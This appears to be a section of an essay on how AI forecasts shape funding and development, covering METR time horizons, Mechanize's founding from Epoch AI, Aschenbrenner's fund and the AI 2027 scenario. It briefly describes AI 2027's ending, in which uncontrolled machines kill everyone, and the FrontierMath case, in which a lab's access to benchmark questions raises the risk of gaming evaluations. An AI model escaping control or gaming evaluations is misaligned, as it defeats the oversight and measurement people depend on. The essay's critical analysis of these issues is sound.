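In 2010, an introduction to one investor could decide whether a company like DeepMind got started. A forecaster in 2026 is unlikely to have that much influence through any single reader, because people who want to build AGI can usually find money and colleagues without help. But many more people read forecasts now, including politicians and the managers of very large funds, and a small effect on each could add up. Some forecasters have also gone on to build or finance AI themselves.

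### What has changed since 2010

Building AGI has become an ordinary company goal. In August 2026 Hassabis told Google DeepMind's staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and was giving up daily management to concentrate on what comes next. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told them they had to accelerate, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Legg needed Kurzweil's book to persuade him that a goal his profession dismissed was within reach. A student today can get the same message from one of the world's largest companies, so another forecast does less to persuade them.

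Founders can also raise money far more easily now. DeepMind raised about £2 million in its first round. Dina (2026) reported in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that two researchers who had left Anthropic after barely a year raised $200 million in June 2026 for Mirendil, a company that aims to build AI that improves AI. That is almost 90 times what Thiel's side paid for its share of DeepMind. Mirendil's aim is close to the self-improving machine that Good described in the 1960s.

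The largest companies spend much more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. At that rate they would spend Thiel's $2.25 million roughly every minute and a half, though some of the money pays for data centres that serve ordinary business customers. If a new AI company loses an investor and finds another within a month, the lost investor has at most a month's worth of influence under the speed-up formula.

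Forecasts may now pose a larger risk by raising existing companies' AI budgets than by inspiring another founder like Hassabis. If forecasts persuaded those four companies to spend 1% more, the extra $7 billion would be more than 3,000 times Thiel's investment. However, each dollar buys less progress than it did in 2010, and nobody has shown that forecasts drive these budgets, which also depend on customers and rivals.

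The audience for these forecasts has changed too. The Singularity Summit's audience had bought tickets to hear about the singularity. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, found readers among investors, researchers and policymakers in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026).

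Forecasts have also become more precise. In 2009 Legg's 90% range was 18 years wide, and he based part of his case on a guess about neuroscience. The nonprofit METR now measures what AI systems can do. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

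In early 2025 the best models had horizons of about an hour, and the horizon seemed to be doubling every seven months. Patel said in an interview that spring that if the trend continued, AI could by 2030 do tasks that take people a month or a year. A month's work is about 170 hours, which is between seven and eight doublings from one hour, so at that pace the horizon would reach a month in mid-2029. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found a much faster pace since 2024, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a month's work in the second half of 2027.

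So with a better measurement, the forecast date still depends on the growth rate, as it did for Kurzweil. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a length the best models have already reached. Extending the curve to a month's work goes beyond what METR can check.

The choice of curve matters even more. The forecaster Ege Erdil pointed out in an interview with Patel that AI had automated only a tiny fraction of the economy. Extrapolating that fraction would put full automation centuries away. Erdil rejected that forecast too, but used it to show that no existing trend leads directly to a date for full automation.

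### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Erdil had been a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and publishes forecasts. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022. On 17 April 2025 they and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, announced a start-up to help automate all work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, wrote that the company would build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn by trial and error to use a computer, coordinate with others and cope with interruptions.

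Their reasons were economic. Workers in the United States earn around $18 trillion a year, and workers worldwide more than three times as much. The founders thought automating all this labour would probably create great abundance, and they wanted it to happen "as soon as possible".

They had worked out much of this argument as forecasters. In an Epoch podcast from before they left, Erdil and Barnett disagreed with the popular idea that AI's main contribution will come from "a country of geniuses in a data center", because very little of the economy's income goes to scientists and a great deal goes to people doing ordinary jobs. Erdil added that mathematics is only one input to technological progress, so automating mathematicians would leave perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks. AI lacked the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something went wrong, and the company set out to supply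 training for that.

Unlike Legg, they did not think AGI was close. Erdil told Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu's date was perhaps five years earlier. Besiroglu explained their reasoning. Since AlexNet in 2012, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI had gained a major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, about once for every three factors of ten.

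He thought several more abilities were missing, including acting independently over long periods. But the world could afford only three or four more tenfold increases before data centres and power stations took up a sizeable share of its output. By this rule, that growth would deliver about one more major ability, and the rest would depend on slower progress.

The weakness of this method is that nobody knows how to count abilities. Erdil had also been too cautious before. In late 2023 he thought AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away, and by early 2025 he had cut this to 30, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He argued that AI couldn't act independently, citing Anthropic's model Claude, which had spent two days stuck in a cave in a Pokémon game. Time horizons on METR's software tasks have since risen from about one hour to at least 16, so his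 evidence is now much weaker, though remote work includes more than software.

This case suggests that a forecast may not need a near date to recruit someone. Legg had planned a career around his date, but Mechanize's founders could pursue a goal they thought was twenty years off because the company could sell something useful along the way, starting with training for AI that writes software.

The announcement quickly drew criticism. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that one of Epoch's own directors had joked that it was just what he had wanted for his birthday. *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025) described worries that the company would damage Epoch's reputation. One critic wrote to Besiroglu that the news seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more powerful AI.

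Critics already had a reason to be suspicious. In late 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. A month later it revealed that OpenAI had paid for the whole project and had access to almost all the questions. Epoch apologised. A company with the questions knows what outsiders will measure and can use them to check its own progress.

Mechanize also shows how easily a small company of this kind can now find a buyer. Early in 2026 it disclosed that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so investors bought less than 2% of it. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the staff and license the technology. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported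 in September that Google had completed the hiring deal. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind in August, and Mechanize was continuing under a new chief executive.

Among the recent cases, this is the closest to the DeepMind pattern, because a group that studied AI's future produced the founders of a capability project. But these founders were forecasters themselves. They had not misread someone else's warning, and they never presented their own forecast as a warning. Epoch gave them expertise and a reputation, and well-connected investors such as Patel and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison gave them money.

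The effect on the pace of AI is probably smaller. Google wanted the team because some of its recent models had done badly at programming, where Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. Better programming models would let Google catch up, so the deal adds more competition than new abilities. If Mechanize had never existed, Google could also have hired other people or bought similar training elsewhere.

### An essay that became a fund

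Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages on the coming decade of AI. He combined the growth in computing power with improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Counting algorithms partly fills a gap in Kurzweil's method, which had no comparable way to measure software.

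The calculation still depends on a judgement about how much ability each increase will add. Aschenbrenner argued that models were already more capable than they seemed, and that developers could make more of this ability usable by removing constraints, for example by giving models better tools and more context. Besiroglu replied, when Patel put the idea to him, that someone could have said the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but that adding text to it would not have produced a general intelligence.

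In the essay, Aschenbrenner warned that laboratories were protecting their secrets badly and that nobody had a reliable way to control machines smarter than people. He also wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China, so a reader could take the essay as a reason for caution or for hurry. He started an investment fund named after the essay.

*Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German article for investors, dates the launch to the end of 2024 and names Carl Shulman, a former researcher at the Singularity Institute, as his partner. According to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, the first backers were the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the technology investor Nat Friedman, and Daniel Gross of Meta. Patrick Collison, Friedman and Gross also backed Mechanize.

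The fund then grew very fast. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* cites a report of gains above 1,000% since launch. Borrowing contributed to the growth but nearly destroyed the fund in July 2026. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). When shares in memory-chip makers fell by about 30%, his banks demanded more collateral, and his sales to raise it pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, bought most of his listed shares at a discount.

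| When | Reported size of the fund | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | About $225 million | *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* |
| August 2025 | $1.5 billion | PYMNTS |
| Mid-2026 | More than $20 billion | Hedgeweek |
| Early July 2026 | About $45 billion, including loans and private holdings | *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* |
| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion | Roytburg |

The last reported total is still about $10 billion. Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse*, reports a November filing that lists $1.58 billion of positions, but such filings leave out private holdings, so they don't show the fund's full size. The fund gained 439% in the first half of the year and lost 65% in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September.

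Aschenbrenner clearly became a funder because of his own forecast. How much his money sped up AI is less clear. When a fund buys listed shares, it usually pays another shareholder rather than the company, which gains only if a higher share price later helps it raise money. Fortune (2026) found that the fund's disclosed holdings were mostly in electricity and computing companies, not companies that develop AI models.

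The fund also invested in private companies, including MatX, a chip start-up, and Anthropic, which did not list its shares until November 2026. The Anthropic stake was large enough for Aschenbrenner to try to sell $3.5 billion of it during the July crisis. But Anthropic had plenty of willing investors by then, so his money probably replaced money that others would have invested.

Aschenbrenner shared an office with Patel and held happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the summit, these gatherings let people with ideas about AGI meet people with money. But most of the guests already worked on AGI, so there were fewer newcomers to recruit.

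Aschenbrenner now uses forecasts to explain his investments to the people whose money he manages. In a letter to investors that November, he said his mistake was the borrowing and that he still believed his forecast about AI. He also wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that his fund expected Anthropic's revenue to reach an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more restrictive assumptions. Outside analysts expected $130 billion for the whole of 2027. An annual rate at the end of a fast-growing year is higher than that year's revenue, but the gap is still very large.

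According to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, the fund's manager ended the letter by predicting "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless governments ban AI. In 2024 he could have been describing what he feared as much as what he hoped for. After a reported 65% loss in the third quarter, he also needed his investors to stay, so they should discount the prediction.

### The warning in *AI 2027*

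Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, whose blog had attacked OpenAI's original plan ten years earlier. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own AI research in 2027 while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending the race continues and the machines kill everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control.

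Erdil and Barnett recalled a public discussion in November 2023 in which Erdil's and Kokotajlo's timelines differed by about a factor of ten. Kokotajlo, who expected AI to transform the world within a few years, set up a nonprofit and wrote a warning. Erdil, who thought the transformation would take decades, started a company, Mechanize, to bring it about. People's views about whether AI is dangerous seem to predict what they do better than their timelines do, although two people are a very small sample.

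The best-known reader of *AI 2027* was JD Vance, the American vice-president, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Vinge had objected to bans on similar grounds in 1993. A forecast that describes a race can strengthen the belief that it is too dangerous for one side to stop.

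Vance's answer shows that a reader can accept much of a warning and still reject the remedy, which is the part of the DeepMind story that *AI 2027* has repeated so far. His answer doesn't show that the scenario made him more eager to race, since he could have worried about China without it. *AI 2027* has not visibly produced a founder or funder, but Legg co-founded DeepMind nine years after reading Kurzweil's book, so it is too early to rule one out.

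Listeners can also hear the warning and the business plan from the same interviewer. Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander, and shortly afterwards Erdil and Besiroglu, founders of Mechanize. He disclosed that he had invested in the company, and in the interview he argued for shorter timelines than they did. He may have invested for reasons unrelated to his timelines, but a listener persuaded by them would also have heard about an investment opportunity.

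### Measurements that laboratories quote

METR tests models partly to find out when they can do dangerous things without supervision, and AI companies use its results to describe how fast they are progressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites METR's horizons and says they are doubling roughly every four months. It adds that if the trend holds, AI in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

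This differs from the DeepMind pattern because Anthropic already existed and knew a great deal about its own models. METR can only test a model that a developer has already trained, so its results rarely teach the developer how to build the next one. Outsiders such as investors, regulators and rival companies learn the most from these results. A steady curve may lead investors to put in more money and regulators to act sooner.

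Public scores also give companies a reason to train models for long tasks, since a long time horizon attracts attention. Companies would want to do this anyway, because customers pay for AI that can finish a day's work unaided. METR's influence on their priorities is therefore probably modest, and certainly smaller than that of a company that sells training for those tasks.

### When forecasts support restraint

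Forecasts of fast progress also encourage calls to slow down. Critics of the AI race published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, and Amodei made his own appeal in September. In 2010 the Singularity Institute had nobody to ask to slow down, because no company was close to AGI. The few companies now at the frontier could slow progress considerably if they agreed to, or if governments forced them to.

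Such appeals can also affect investors. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that comments by Amodei and Altman in September made investors worry about a slowdown in AI development. In October, shares in companies Aschenbrenner had invested in fell. SharonAI, which rents out computing power, lost 58%, and its larger competitor Nebius lost 35%.

Investors were also worried about AI companies' debts and the possibility that American elections would hold up data centres, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from talk of restraint. Still, investors did treat a slowdown as bad news for AI companies. Musk reacted to Hassabis's warning by buying a stake in DeepMind, but companies or governments might now act on a warning, which gives investors a reason to hold back.
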